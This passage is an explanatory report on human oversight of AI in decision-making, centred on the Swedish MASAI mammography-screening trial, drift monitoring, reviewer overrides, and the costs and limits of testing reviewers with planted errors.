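The best evidence on allocation comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast-cancer screening. European programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. Lång (2023) cites a meta-analysis in which the second reader found 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300 extra readings.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, tested whether AI could direct second readers to the mammograms where they were most useful. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, so every woman still had at least one human reader. Mammograms that the software failed to score went to standard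 double reading.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and hardly any more false alarms. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, mentions a study in which a reading took about two and a half minutes with or without AI. At that speed, the 48,444 readings saved would have taken about 2,000 hours.

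The main outcome was the number of cancers found between screening rounds, because a rise in cancers found at screening could mislead if many of the extra ones were harmless. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 of these between-round cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had set out to accept up to 20% more with AI, and the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the AI group passed narrowly. *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) reported this as a 12% reduction, but the difference could be due to chance.

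The trial compared radiologists working with AI to radiologists working alone. It shows that the pair met the weaker standard, but it did not test the demanding one because no group had the AI decide by itself. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Most of the 16 radiologists were very experienced, and all the mammograms came from one make of machine. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises a German study of 463,094 women that also found more cancers with AI (6.7 per 1,000 compared with 5.7) without more recalls, but that study was not randomised.

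Hernström and colleagues let radiologists see the risk score from the start, but told them to finish reading the image before turning on the AI's marks. They wanted the score to lead readers to recall fewer women with low scores and look harder at those with high ones. The same influence causes automation bias, and it helps as long as the scores are accurate. If a woman with cancer got a low score, her image would go to a single reader who already expected to find nothing.

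The software flagged 655 mammograms as extra-high risk. The radiologists had instructions to recall the women unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9%. Recalling the other 400 or so would have raised total recalls from 1,110 to about 1,510. Hernström and colleagues conclude that radiologists need the final decision to keep false alarms down. The low number of false alarms supports this conclusion, but a full answer would require knowing how many of those 400 women later developed cancer.

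### Checks beyond the reviewer

A single reviewer will struggle to notice a machine slowly getting worse, known as drift. If its error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, a doctor who handles 50 cases a week will see, on average, one error a week instead of one a fortnight. A hospital that audits 200 cases a week will find about 40 errors in ten weeks instead of 20, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose risk estimates had become unreliable without anyone noticing in routine use.

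Some warning signs appear before the outcomes are known. The makers of the MASAI software calibrated it to put about a tenth of mammograms in each risk group, but only 7.2% scored 10. The difference may just reflect which women came for screening, but that share determines how many mammograms get a second reader, so a clinic should monitor it. Rerunning the same old cases after every update would reveal changes in the software, though not in the patients.

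A second channel can catch errors that the first misses, if the two are independent. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional double reading. This design keeps the radiologists' initial judgements free of the AI's influence, but it saves none of the readings that MASAI saved.

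Reviewers also need protection when they reject a machine's output. An override should take no more paperwork than an approval, unlike in Nevada's plan for unemployment rulings. Managers should judge an override by what the reviewer knew at the time. A refusal must also reach whoever acts on the output, which did not happen at the Baltimore County school.

Staff should report errors they caught as well as those that caused harm, since the same error may get past the next person. Reports are more useful with a count of how often people used the system, which the reports about the TruDi navigation system lacked. Staff will also report more if their reports don't go into their disciplinary files.

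### What overseers say about the job

Reviewers may stop checking because the work is dull or seems pointless. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors read at least five conversations a week and commented on the AI's behaviour. They found the work manageable but repetitive, weren't sure how the AI was supposed to behave, and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything.

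After two months, the researchers gave the tutors new tools. The tutors liked a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for discussing odd cases with one another. But they still doubted that their comments mattered, and the researchers had in fact used the comments to change the AI only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't make up for interventions that have no visible effect.

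The study was small, the stakes were low, and nobody measured how many errors the tutors caught. Its findings still suggest that telling reviewers what happened after they overrode the machine would be an easy improvement. A filter that lets reviewers choose the interesting cases needs more caution, because somebody else then has to check the boring ones.

### What testing costs and where it is unsafe

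Reviewing 300 planted errors at two minutes each takes ten hours, but preparing them takes much longer. If two experts each spend 15 minutes per case agreeing on the right answer, that adds 150 hours of expert time. The cases also need replacing over time. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had about 1,000 threat images for each type of X-ray machine and replaced at least a tenth of them every year.

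Trials that measure real outcomes take far more people and time. The MASAI trial enrolled over 100,000 women, and its main result came almost five years after the first enrolment. By then a supplier may have replaced the software, and a hospital that buys the new version has to judge how much of the old evidence still applies.

In some settings, nobody should plant errors to test reviewers. A false position on a surgeon's screen could lead the surgeon to injure the patient before anyone revealed the test, and a false collision warning in a cockpit could cause a collision. A fake facial recognition match could send armed officers after an innocent person. In a real trial or bail hearing, a false risk score would deceive the judge and the defendant, and a later correction might not undo its influence.

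Surgeons can train on models and recorded operations, pilots in simulators, and police on closed cases. Results from these exercises probably show reviewers at their best, because they know when they are being tested. Airport screeners, by contrast, know that they may be tested but don't know which bag contains the test.

A court can test judges on old bail cases with altered scores, as long as no live case depends on their answers. This would show whether judges notice a wrong score on replayed cases, but not whether they would notice one in a hearing with the defendant present. To study real hearings without deceiving anyone, a court can show judges the genuine score in a randomly chosen half of cases, as Dane County did.
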